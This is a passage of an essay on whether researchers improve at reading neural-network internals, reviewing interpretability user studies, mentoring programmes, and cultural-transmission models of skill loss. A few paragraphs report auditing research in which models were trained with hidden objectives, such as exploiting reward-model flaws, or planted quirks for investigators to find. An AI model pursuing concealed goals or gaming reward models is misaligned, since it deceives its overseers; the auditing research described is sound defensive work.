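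The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable when the program is so much stronger than the player, but a grandmaster who found a different move that was just as good got no credit. The researchers could have used a second strong program to check for such moves. They also didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts a month later, won more games with them or could teach them to a colleague.

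### Passing on a machine's discovery

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) did test whether people would pass on what a machine had found, using a much simpler game. Players made ten moves through a network whose links added or subtracted points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. A player who accepted three early losses of 50 points reached links worth 400 each and could earn up to 2,650. A program discovered this strategy after about five minutes of training, but people rarely found it.

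The researchers recruited 1,155 people online and arranged them in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations included three machine players, all in the first generation. From the second generation on, each person chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then played alone for the next generation to watch. Only one of the 600 people in the populations without machines discovered the strategy. People picked it up at first in all 15 populations with machines, and it survived to the last generation in nine of them.

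In the populations that had started with machines, roughly 30% to 50% of people in each generation could describe the strategy in writing. Their successors never saw these descriptions, so demonstration alone was enough to pass the strategy on. But although the strategy fits in one sentence, 40% of the populations lost it within four generations. A chess concept that its discoverers struggle to describe would probably be harder to preserve, though a teacher who could explain it as well as demonstrate it might help.

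The learners also had the advantage of seeing how many points each possible teacher had scored, and about 87% of them chose the one with the highest score. In the researchers' computer simulations, good strategies failed to last when learners had trouble telling which players were doing well. People entering interpretability have no such score when they choose a mentor, so they have to rely largely on reputation, as Go players did when they gave up a decent move because Go Seigen disliked it.

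## Whether people get better at reading neural networks

A Go player can check whether a year of study helped by comparing games from before and after it, but people who read neural networks have no such record. Researchers have scored people's readings in several experiments, but no study appears to have followed trainees over months to see whether their accuracy rose. The closest evidence compares experienced people with beginners on a single occasion.

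### Choosing the right photograph

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can predict what excites a unit in InceptionV1, where a unit is a group of neurons that respond to the same thing in different parts of an image. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly excited the unit, and the other side showed nine that had the opposite effect. Between them were two new photographs, and participants had to pick the one that excited the unit. They then saw the correct answer.

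In the first experiment, ten people who knew about networks of this kind chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better. However, the questions favoured photographs in one respect, because the right answers shared any misleading coincidences with the reference photographs, such as the clocks among the images that activate a curve detector most strongly.

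In a second experiment, Borowski and colleagues compared ten experts with 13 lay people. They had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still turn up 44% of the time. There was no clear trend among the experts either. Those who had worked more with synthetic images did worse with them in one experiment and better in the other, and some of the experience subgroups contained only one person.

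This is evidence against a special skill, but only for an easy task. The researchers chose photographs from the two extremes of each unit's activation to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. Similarly, radiologists have little or no advantage over novices when lesions are obvious, and do better mainly when they are faint. The groups were also small. Each person answered 160 main questions, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about three percentage points from luck in those answers alone. Variation in people's ability would widen it. The experts qualified by knowing about image-recognition networks, so they may not have spent much time reading units.

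Many participants in the study, especially the lay people, said that seeing the answer after each question helped them find new strategies. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers repeated some of the questions. Accuracy rose slightly with photographs and fell slightly with synthetic images, but many participants remembered the questions, so we can't tell from this whether they had learned to read units.

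### Harder questions, and people who came back

Someone who understands what activates a unit should be able to predict how its response changes when part of an image is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different patch of each with a plain square, and asked participants which copy activated the unit more.

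Crowd workers got 60% right with no reference images and 67% with synthetic ones. Other kinds of reference image helped about as much as the synthetic ones. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible scored 63%, without any information about the unit. The displays that researchers had relied on for years therefore improved on this commonsense rule by only about four points.

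Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1% to 6% better than the crowd workers, even though they had designed the task and had good reason to concentrate. Each answered 900 main questions, which covered 180 pairs of pictures with five kinds of reference. If people learned to read units simply by looking at many of them, the researchers might have had a larger advantage. But nobody told them the answers as they went along, so the result doesn't rule out learning from feedback.

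Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the earlier matching task with nine networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all nine. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The participants had learned what the images that most strongly activated a unit looked like, but not much about how the unit responded to other images.

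These harder questions would be a natural test of expertise, since the crowd workers' scores leave plenty of room for improvement. Nobody seems to have given the questions to experienced researchers.

The 2023 study may also contain evidence about practice that nobody has analysed. Zimmermann and colleagues barred people from taking part twice because they might have learned from the first session, but technical problems let some people do so anyway. The researchers excluded 10,570 responses for this reason alone, but published them with the rest of the data. If the anonymised records still show which sessions belong to the same person, it would be easy to check whether people did better the second time. A clear gain would be the first direct evidence that practice helps, though a lack of improvement would not mean much because each session had only 40 main questions.

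Feedback doesn't guarantee learning. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people tried to learn how a text classifier made its decisions. They could edit an example and watch the prediction and its explanation change. On new examples, they predicted the classifier's output only slightly better than chance, and people who had seen explanations did no better than those who had not. This held even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word. The task was to predict a model's decisions, not to read its internals, but the result is a reason to doubt that newcomers will pick up the skill by playing with an interactive tool.

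### Readers of language-model features

Studies with SAE features have mostly tested the features, or the descriptions AI models write for them, and used people as a check. This makes it hard to learn anything about the people.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on a system that searches medical documents. Five medical experts each read AI-written descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each feature would be active on one accompanying passage. The experts' averaged answers were right in 27 of the 30 cases. In the other three, the feature was active when the averaged answer was that it would not be.

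That is a good result for the descriptions, but the researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so it does not show how well descriptions of ordinary features would do. The average also does not show how well each expert did. The experts were applying descriptions that someone else had written, rather than working out what each feature was from a set of snippets.

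People may need little training to apply a description of a feature. In *C²R* (2026), a study of how to train better SAEs, three people with no special expertise each made 450 predictions about when features would be active. Their answers matched an AI model's 97.3% of the time. The researchers were testing whether the AI model could stand in for people, so they reported how often the answers agreed, not how often either was correct.

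In *ICA Lens* (2026), experts did the harder job of finding a label. They looked at 150 randomly chosen components from three language models. A component is a direction in the activations, found by a method other than SAEs. The experts gave 127 components their highest rating. The researchers tried some of the labels on new prompts, but the rating was still the experts' own judgement, and people can be just as confident when they are wrong.

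In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched five PhD students try to read features with a new tool called SAEfarer. The students already knew about sparse autoencoders and spent half an hour exploring a model that sorts news articles by topic. They liked the tool but found some features hard to interpret. Sometimes a student typed in text that should have activated a feature but didn't. One reason was that the tool showed only a few words around each activation, while the feature could depend on words earlier in the article. The researchers wanted to improve the tool, so they collected the students' opinions and did not score their readings.

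### The search for a hidden objective

Reading single features is only a small part of an investigator's work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave people a more realistic problem. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

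Three teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they studied SAE features, searched the data and tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites the exercise as a case where inspecting active features helped people identify a planted behaviour.

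The exercise shows that people with good tools and enough access can find something they haven't been told about, but it is much weaker evidence about skill. The only team that failed was also the only one without access to the internals and the data, so lack of access is the obvious explanation, although with one such team it could also have been bad luck. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show that reading features was necessary. Measuring skill would require giving the same access to teams with different amounts of experience, then testing them again on a second model to see whether they had improved.

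An investigator can have a good tool and still not know what to do with its output. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them. Some tools that did well when tested alone failed to help the investigator. It did best with tools that generated varied prompts and used only the model's answers, though tools for examining the internals sometimes helped. People may have the same difficulty, but the study didn't test them.

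### Displays that misled their readers

Practice can only help if the display contains the right information. Two well-known studies found that it sometimes doesn't.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, and some popular kinds of saliency map hardly changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so those maps could not have been showing what the original network had learned. The maps' convincing detail came from the photograph, which is the danger that Olah and Jermyn describe.

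*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes a similar problem with text. Within one collection of text, the sentences that most activated a given neuron in the language model BERT often had something obvious in common. With sentences from another collection, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else, but someone who had looked at only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the pattern. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its top examples can resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the neuron.

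SAE features can also mislead by failing to fire where a reader would expect them to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave an AI model the snippets for a feature, had it write similar texts, and checked whether the feature fired on them. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that looked very easy to interpret by the usual automatic score, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

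The AI model might have written poor imitations, so the researchers also asked people to compare texts with the original snippets without telling them where each text came from. The people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its snippets, compared with 83% of real snippets. Practice at looking at snippets wouldn't help a reader predict these failures, because people can't see what makes the difference there, so they would have to try new texts on the feature.

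Snippets still have some use, since only about 6% of the features that looked clear had this problem to a serious degree. But Tian and colleagues left out most of the features they had sampled, including many that no longer fired once the researchers had shortened the text around them. The problem could be more common among the omitted features.

### Are there cues, and does feedback arrive?

Kahneman and Klein held that an intuition can be trusted only if there are valid cues and people have had a good chance to learn them. Both conditions can hold when people predict which inputs excite a unit most. People scored 92% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, so the photographs must have contained valid cues. Feedback is also easier to get than in almost any other field. A radiologist may wait years to learn about a missed cancer, but a researcher who wants to know whether a feature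 fires on a sentence can run the sentence through the model and get an exact answer within seconds.

Judging by what they publish, researchers seldom use this to train themselves. The usual display shows the activations along with the text, so readers see the answer before they make a prediction. Hiding the activations until the reader has guessed would turn every feature on Neuronpedia into a practice question. It would also remove part of an obstacle to building a training module for network readers, because questions about whether a unit will fire can be written before anyone has established what the unit does.

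The conditions are much harder to meet for the judgements that matter most, such as whether "curve detector" fully describes what a neuron does, or whether a circuit diagram omits an important step. Running the model doesn't settle these questions. Researchers can get some feedback by changing a feature and watching the output, as Ameisen and colleagues did to test attribution graphs, but several explanations may predict the same result. A reader could become very good at guessing activations and remain poor at explaining them without noticing.

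*PatchLens* (2026) gives an idea of what learning is like without clear feedback. It reports on beginners who used the logit lens, which translates a model's activations at each layer into the words they would favour as output. The beginners noticed things that the researchers considered interesting, but couldn't turn them into general conclusions. They also found the results hard to evaluate. Some had no opinion about whether the method could be trusted, and others trusted it because of their conversations with the researchers rather than anything they had seen in its output.

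One participant with a computing background said afterwards, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers took this as a sign of better calibration, since the same people were making competent observations. They may be right, but showing it would have required questions with known answers.

### Practising on models with known answers

Researchers can get known answers for the harder questions by building them into a network. The neatest way is to compile the network instead of training it. Tracr, a program DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Trainees can then try to work out from the internals what the code does, and check their answer against the code. But a compiler lays out a computation much more cleanly than training does. Someone who had practised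 only on compiled networks might fail on a trained one, as the pigeons did on new breast masses.

Trainees can use interventions to check their predictions about real models, although only on narrower questions. A trainee writes down which words will become less likely when a feature is switched off, then switches it off to check. This is the text equivalent of covering part of a photograph, and the modest scores on that task suggest that trainees would have a lot to learn.

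Planted behaviours are the most realistic material for practising auditing, but also the most likely to give auditors bad habits. Researchers usually create them by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a small, specialised set of texts. Szablewski and colleagues examined how much the details of this training matter. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk showed up in the models' answers about equally often.

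The versions still differed widely in how easy they were to interpret. One method used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With this method, an AI investigator found the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that the researchers had trained directly. The figure fell to 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a directly trained model. It was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice. No single way of planting a quirk consistently produced the easiest models to interpret across quirks and methods.

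Fine-tuning a model on one narrow topic can leave traces of that topic in its activations even when the text is about something else. A trainee who had practised on many such models could learn to look for a topic that keeps turning up where it doesn't belong. This cue would work very well in training but might be missing from a model that had picked up a bad habit naturally. The colour of the cancer slides was a similar cue, which helped the pigeons until the researchers removed it. Many of the tests also compared the altered model with its original version, and an auditor often has no clean original.

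Szablewski and colleagues tested AI investigators and automatic scores rather than people, so we can only guess whether people would learn the wrong cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Trainers could reduce the risk of teaching the wrong cues by mixing models made in several ways and testing trainees on a kind they have never seen. They should also include models with nothing planted in them. In an auditing exercise everyone knows there is something to find, so a person who tends to see hidden objectives everywhere is not penalised for it.

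### A trial that would settle the matter

A good trial would randomly assign newcomers to one of three groups. The first group practises for 20 hours over a month, predicting which texts activate a feature and what happens when someone switches it off, and sees the right answer after each question. The second group spends the same time on the same displays but never sees the answers. The third reads an illustrated sheet of common traps, like the one used for chick sexing, and does not practise. If the first group does better than the second, people learn something from feedback that they don't learn from looking alone. If the third does as well as the first, most of the skill can be written on a page.

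Everyone would take a test before training, another straight afterwards and a third after three months. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) is a useful model for the tests. It alternated short training sessions with questions about new images, and chose the questions so that a participant who merely recognised the object in the picture would score only 50%. The tests here would use features that nobody had practised on. Many questions would concern weak activations and near misses, where crowd workers have done badly. Participants would not see automatic explanations.

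People would also have to write their own explanations, since that is closer to the real work. These could be scored as in *From Input to Output* (2026), a study of an AI agent, where an explanation passes only if it scores at least 0.8 both on covering the cases where the feature fires and on excluding cases just outside its boundary. The agent built up its skill on 200 features and was then tested on 50 others, followed by features from a different model. No one seems to have done the same with people.

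The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose the test has 200 questions and people typically get 75% right. Suppose also that their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.05^2 + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200} \approx 0.0034$$

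Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ² combines real variation in ability with luck on the test. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of four percentage points, n is about 34 people per group, or roughly 100 in all. At the $15 an hour that Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to pay in 2023, 20 hours of practice for everyone in the first two groups would cost about $20,000. Detecting a difference of two points would take four times as many people.

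The test on new features matters most, because if the group with feedback improved only on features it had practised with, its members would have memorised them. If they predicted activations better but did not write better explanations, they would have learned a narrow skill that automatic tools could probably replace. A separate exercise with planted behaviours could train people on models made in one way and test them on models made in another, to check directly whether they had learned the wrong cues.

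Experienced researchers should take the same tests, ideally every year, with new features of similar difficulty and the same tools each time. A single comparison with newcomers would be hard to interpret, because people who are good at reading networks may be more likely to stay in the field. Following the same people would largely avoid that problem. If their scores stayed flat for several years while their confidence rose, researchers would have good reason to stop treating years of experience as a sign of accurate readings.

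## Teaching newcomers, and keeping more than is lost

Even if practice makes someone better at reading networks, the field loses that skill when they leave unless somebody has learned it from them. Interpretability researchers have put a lot of work into teaching newcomers but have measured very little of what the newcomers learn.

### From tutorials to a first project

Neel Nanda, who has mentored many new researchers in the field, advised newcomers in 2025 to spend at most a month on the basics and learn the rest by doing research. The basics include writing a small transformer from scratch, for which Nanda recommends ARENA, an online set of coding exercises. Newcomers should also be able to code a few standard techniques. One is finding the inputs that most activate a unit. Another is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to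 see whether the output changes.

One beginner's exercise gives a result within hours. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through the small model GPT-2, and subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. Adding this difference back while GPT-2 writes should make its text more cheerful. The learner checks whether it did by having a second language model rate the text.

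People then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda tells them to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong. Longer projects then run in sprints of a week or two, and at the end of each sprint people should drop the project unless it looks really promising. Skills with faster feedback come first, so people start by learning to run and interpret experiments. What researchers call taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, comes later because it can take months to find out whether an idea was any good.

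Kahneman and Klein would probably approve of the quick feedback, but most of it shows newcomers whether their code works and whether an experiment came out as they expected. They could finish the whole course without anyone scoring their readings of unfamiliar displays. Nanda does warn that feeling convinced of a hypothesis is very different from its being true, but newcomers need scored practice as well.

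### What each way of teaching can carry

Guides and exercises are best at passing on what Collins called relational knowledge, the things experts could have written down but hadn't. Nanda, for example, names lines of research that were popular for a year or so and that newcomers often still work on because they are catching up on old papers. Papers seldom include this kind of information. Repeating exercises also builds some fluency, though mostly in programming rather than in interpreting what is inside a model.

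Many researchers share notebooks, documents that combine code with its output, so that anyone can rerun or change an analysis. A notebook records the layer, the prompts and the small settings, including those the researcher never thought to mention. The British laser builders would have benefited from something similar, since nobody had told them where to put the capacitor. But a notebook usually contains only the analysis that worked, without the displays its author rejected along the way.

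Interactive articles let readers browse many more examples than would fit in a paper. This could build readers' skill if the articles hid the activations until readers had guessed them.

Nanda has also published recordings of research sessions, which are close to the library of experts at work that Nintil proposed. Viewers can see false starts and how much checking an experienced researcher considers enough. They may pick up some somatic and collective knowledge this way. But nobody corrects them, so they may copy an expert's pace and confidence without the accuracy.

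A mentor can point at something in the learner's own display and ask them to look again, much as Checkhov could show the Glasgow team how to grease a thread. Mentors also pass on what other researchers currently find convincing. This is collective knowledge, and it goes out of date too quickly for a textbook. In the MATS programme, newcomers work full-time for several months under an experienced researcher, usually meeting weekly, and write a paper. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made, and recommends that trainees put the mentor's views into their own words and ask for corrections. But Nanda also thinks many mentors are not great researchers, and a trusting apprentice learns a mentor's bad habits along with the good ones.

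There is little data on outcomes. Nanda reports that people completely new to the field can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. This is evidence that mentoring helps newcomers produce research that reviewers accept. It is weaker evidence that they learn to read models well, because the programme chooses its trainees, the mentors help with the papers, and reviewers can rarely check whether an interpretation is correct.

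Nanda also found one group of trainees strikingly better than the group six months earlier, and credits a good part of the improvement to better language models for writing code. Someone who compared only the two groups' papers might have mistaken the effect of these tools for greater skill.

### Research debt

Well before any of these programmes had taught many people, Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on InceptionV1, was worried about how newcomers would learn the field's ideas. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) argue that researchers routinely stop work on an idea once they have published it, leaving everyone else to struggle with a poor explanation. They use "research debt" to mean this unfinished work of explaining.

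They describe the cost with a simple formula. Suppose each of N researchers spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding the work of each of the others. Each person then spends about a + bN hours. If a is 40 and b is 2, each person spends 80 hours in a field of 20 people and 440 hours in a field of 200. If everyone in the larger field spent 80 hours explaining, and this halved their readers' time, each person's total would fall to 280 hours. Without such an effort, people eventually specialise and stop trying to follow each other's work.

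Olah and Carter also say that some researchers have a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has shared publicly. In Collins's terms, much of this must be relational knowledge, and a field could recover it by paying people to write. It would not be cheap. Olah and Carter think that a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much understanding as discovering it did, so researchers cannot leave the job to people without expertise. (Two outsiders did write the chick-sexing sheet, but only with an expert's help.)

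Their essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that also published *Feature Visualization* and *Curve Detectors*. Its founders hoped that publishing interactive articles and careful explanations in a journal would lead universities to treat them as real contributions and more researchers to write them. The volunteer editors stopped accepting new work in July 2021, giving burnout as one reason (Distill, 2021). They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams and writing, which was about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They also had to decide whether to reject articles by authors they had mentored closely, which was hard on both sides, and their advice often came too late to change the basis of an article.

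The editors no longer believed in the original plan either. Institutions that were open to unusual formats took good articles seriously wherever they were published, and having a journal didn't persuade the others. The editors thought the main obstacle was that such articles take a lot of work and few people have both the scientific and the design skills to make them.

The articles are still online, so a newcomer can study them as easily as in 2021. But the field lost a group of people who would spend a week improving a stranger's explanation. New methods need new explanations, and somebody has to write and improve those too.

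### How many learners a skill needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled when a group of learners will gain or lose skill from one generation to the next (*Demography and Cultural Evolution*, 2004). In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Skill grows if the best learner in each generation tends to surpass the person they copied.

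Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a single peak and a long tail on the right. The peak lies a distance α below the skill of the person they copied, so α measures how much a typical learner loses in copying. The spread of the results is β. If the peak of such a curve is at m, two standard facts follow, where γ is a constant of about 0.577:

- the average result is m + γβ
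- the best of N results is, on average, m + β(γ + ln N)

The next generation copies that best person and typically falls α short, so the new peak is at m + β(γ + ln N) − α. The whole curve has moved by the difference between the new peak and the old one. Average skill z̄ has therefore changed by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(\gamma + \ln N)$$

The field breaks even when the change is zero, which means that ln N = α/β − γ. The break-even number of learners is

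$$N^{*} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - \gamma}$$

If α is five times β, the exponent is 4.42 and the break-even number is about 83. If α is seven times β, the number is about 616.

| α/β | Break-even number of learners | Change per generation with 100 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | +2.2β | +4.5β |
| 5 | 83 | +0.2β | +2.5β |
| 7 | 616 | −1.8β | +0.5β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −3.8β | −1.5β |

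Doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β per generation, because their number enters through a logarithm. When α is five times β, teachers could achieve the same gain by cutting the copying loss by 14%. On these assumptions, a field may build up skill more effectively by improving its teaching than by recruiting.

Variation among learners helps because it makes an unusually good result more likely. A standard curriculum could therefore help less than expected. If it reduced α but also made learners' results more alike, lowering β in the same proportion, α/β would stay the same and so would the break-even number.

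Henrich wanted to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians were the right age and sex to learn any one skill. According to the equation, a fall in N can push a difficult skill below the break-even point while an easier one keeps improving. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared.

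### Does the number of learners really matter?

Archaeologists disagree about the equation and the history. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve. Smaller groups still lost skill, but size mattered less. Increasing the group from 100 learners to 1,000 raises the expected skill of the best learner by 2.3β on Henrich's Gumbel curve, and by about 0.9β on a bell curve with the same variance.

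Vaesen also points out that assuming everyone copies the best person is cautious when explaining a loss, because real learners would lose even more, but too generous when predicting a gain. So the equation is a better guide to how interpretability could lose a skill than to how fast it could build one up.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the explanation altogether. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. The researchers' simulations showed no link between population size and skill when people learned only from their parents or when they copied whatever was most common. The researchers add that people who notice a skill declining can practise more.

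They also dispute the Tasmanian case. Bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy canoes, which are harder to learn. This is a serious problem for Henrich, whose equation implies that the hardest skills should be lost first.

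Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger groups of farmers and herders had richer and more complex toolkits. But when Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, only two found support for population size. Even those two findings could have another cause, because larger societies have more specialists, and specialists get more practice.

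Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Derex and colleagues directly tested the effect of group size. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one on a computer, which scored it by how much food it would catch. Over 15 rounds, the students could see their teammates' designs and scores and improve their own. Most students began with worse tools than those in the video. In the groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were as good as those in the video or better. The groups of 16 did no better than the groups of 8, so the benefit may level off early.

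The net was harder to make than the arrowhead, and larger groups were more likely to keep making it. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. One difficulty is that a large group has more chances to include somebody who can make a net. If each student had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads, whatever the group's size, nobody would make a net in 64% of pairs but in only 3% of groups of 16.

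*Derex et al. reply* (Derex 2014) accepts that this sampling effect may explain the result, and says it is the main way group size should matter. That is a fair answer, because Henrich's equation also gives a larger group more chances of a good result. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The experiment therefore supports the idea that a larger group is less likely to lose a skill altogether, but it is weak evidence that the typical member becomes more skilled.

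A larger experiment found that having more people to learn from can be a disadvantage. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes, mostly in chains of eight generations. Each student studied the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. The best plane available to copy was better for students who saw four. Yet over the eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when students saw one plane and by 0.22 metres when they saw two, and it fell by 0.23 metres when they saw four.

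Students who saw more planes copied them less closely, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Unlike the students in Derex's experiment, they couldn't skip the bad planes, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. A newcomer to interpretability has many papers to read, with no scores attached, and so is more like the students with four planes. A good reading list or mentor may help mainly by reducing the number of papers to choose from.

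### Skills that lapse when people stop practising

A field can also lose a skill when people no longer have a reason to use it. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if designers stopped working on them. The United States had stopped test explosions in 1992, and its weapons laboratories were turning to computer simulation and smaller experiments.

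An article in The Independent argues that part of what warhead designers know exists only in their heads, so it will be lost if they die without training successors. Other people could recover it only slowly, by a process much like the original invention. The warheads and documents would still exist, but the designers' judgement would be missing, such as knowing whether a small change to a tested design is harmless.

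This is a prediction, and it is hard to check because the tests that would show whether younger designers had lost the skill are the ones their predecessors learned from. The argument is more convincing that recovering the skill would be slow than that it would be impossible, since later designers would at least know that a bomb can be built.

Interpretability researchers are in a much better position. No treaty or moratorium stops them from running experiments, and an experiment on a small model costs very little. A person who picked up a neglected method would get feedback the same afternoon. But researchers often abandon methods. By 2025 Nanda thought that small improvements to sparse autoencoders were the tail end of a fad, and that people who had followed the field from a distance were often out of date.

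Reading neurons is one skill the field may have let decline. After most researchers moved to SAE features, newcomers had little reason to learn it. Now that Cammarata and others have made a case for going back to neurons, newcomers can read *Curve Detectors* and can still ask a few of the people who wrote it. If that case had come 20 years later, they might have had only the article to learn from.

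### Is interpretability above the break-even point?

Nobody seems to publish how many people read networks or how long they stay in the field, so there is no reliable value for N in Henrich's equation. A headcount would be too high anyway, because N is the number of learners who copy the best reader, and most newcomers learn from whichever mentor accepts them. If only one in five learns from the best readers, a rough calculation suggests that the field needs about five times as many newcomers to keep its skill from declining.

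Each method may also have its own break-even point, because someone who specialises in attribution graphs does not add to the number of people learning to read attention patterns. A field of several hundred people could contain skills that only a dozen are learning. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* proposes that dividing a population into specialised guilds can make its culture more complex but also make losses more likely.

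Turnover matters most among the most skilled readers. On Henrich's curve, the best learner is ahead of the second best by about β on average. If the best reader moves to other work before anyone has learned from them, the next generation has to copy the runner-up and starts about β lower, which is more than the field would gain by doubling in size. Trainees on programmes of a few months are also less likely to have absorbed skills that take years to learn, and those who soon become mentors will pass on only what they have learned.

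Secrecy can also have a large effect. Suppose 200 people are learning a skill for which α is five times β. If they all share what they know, they gain about 0.9β per generation, but if they are split evenly among four companies that share nothing with each other, each group of 50 loses about 0.5β. Derex and Alex Mesoudi point out in a later review that unwillingness to share information divides a population just as lack of contact does.

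The real barriers are not that high. Companies publish some of their methods and release some of their tools, and people who change jobs take their skill with them, as the laser builders did. Some separation may be useful. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer experiment with people and learning programs in which groups produced the most complex innovations when they were large and only partly connected, presumably because separate groups try different things. (Interpretability researchers already fall into two loosely connected communities.) But in the experiment, this also required information to be easy to acquire. Other groups can build on a published result, but the judgement behind it stays in the company unless somebody demonstrates it.

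α is probably low for much of the work. A learner can copy a notebook exactly and run it the same day. Small open models behave identically for everyone, so a newcomer can look at the same display an expert looked at, which no apprentice learning to hang sapphires could do. Newcomers can also check predictions about activations exactly, in seconds. For skills such as spotting a common artefact or running activation patching correctly, most newcomers probably end up close to their teachers, and even a small field would keep such skills and improve on them.

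It is much less clear for the judgements that matter most, such as when to stop believing an explanation. Feedback on these is slow or missing, good readers are hard to identify, and methods change before many people master them, so α could easily be large. If it is, short generations speed up the loss, because a field below the break-even point loses skill with every cohort and interpretability has a new cohort every few years.

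Researchers could estimate the break-even number by testing teachers and their trainees on the same unfamiliar displays. If G is the gap between the best reader's score and the average trainee's, equal to α − γβ, the break-even number is e to the power G/β. Suppose the best reader gets 85% of the questions right, while that reader's trainees average 75%, with a standard deviation of five points. For a Gumbel distribution, β is the standard deviation divided by 1.28, or 3.9 points here. The break-even number is then about 13, and any active method would have more learners than that. If the trainees averaged 65%, it would be about 170, and researchers would have reason to worry about skills that only a few dozen people were learning.

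## Shared vocabulary: how fast a field learns to name what it sees

Names can reduce what learners lose when they copy a skill. A mentor who points at a neuron and says "curve detector" can pass on in seconds what took Cammarata's team months to establish. But the learner gains little if they and the mentor would apply the term to different neurons.

### How a name guides the eye

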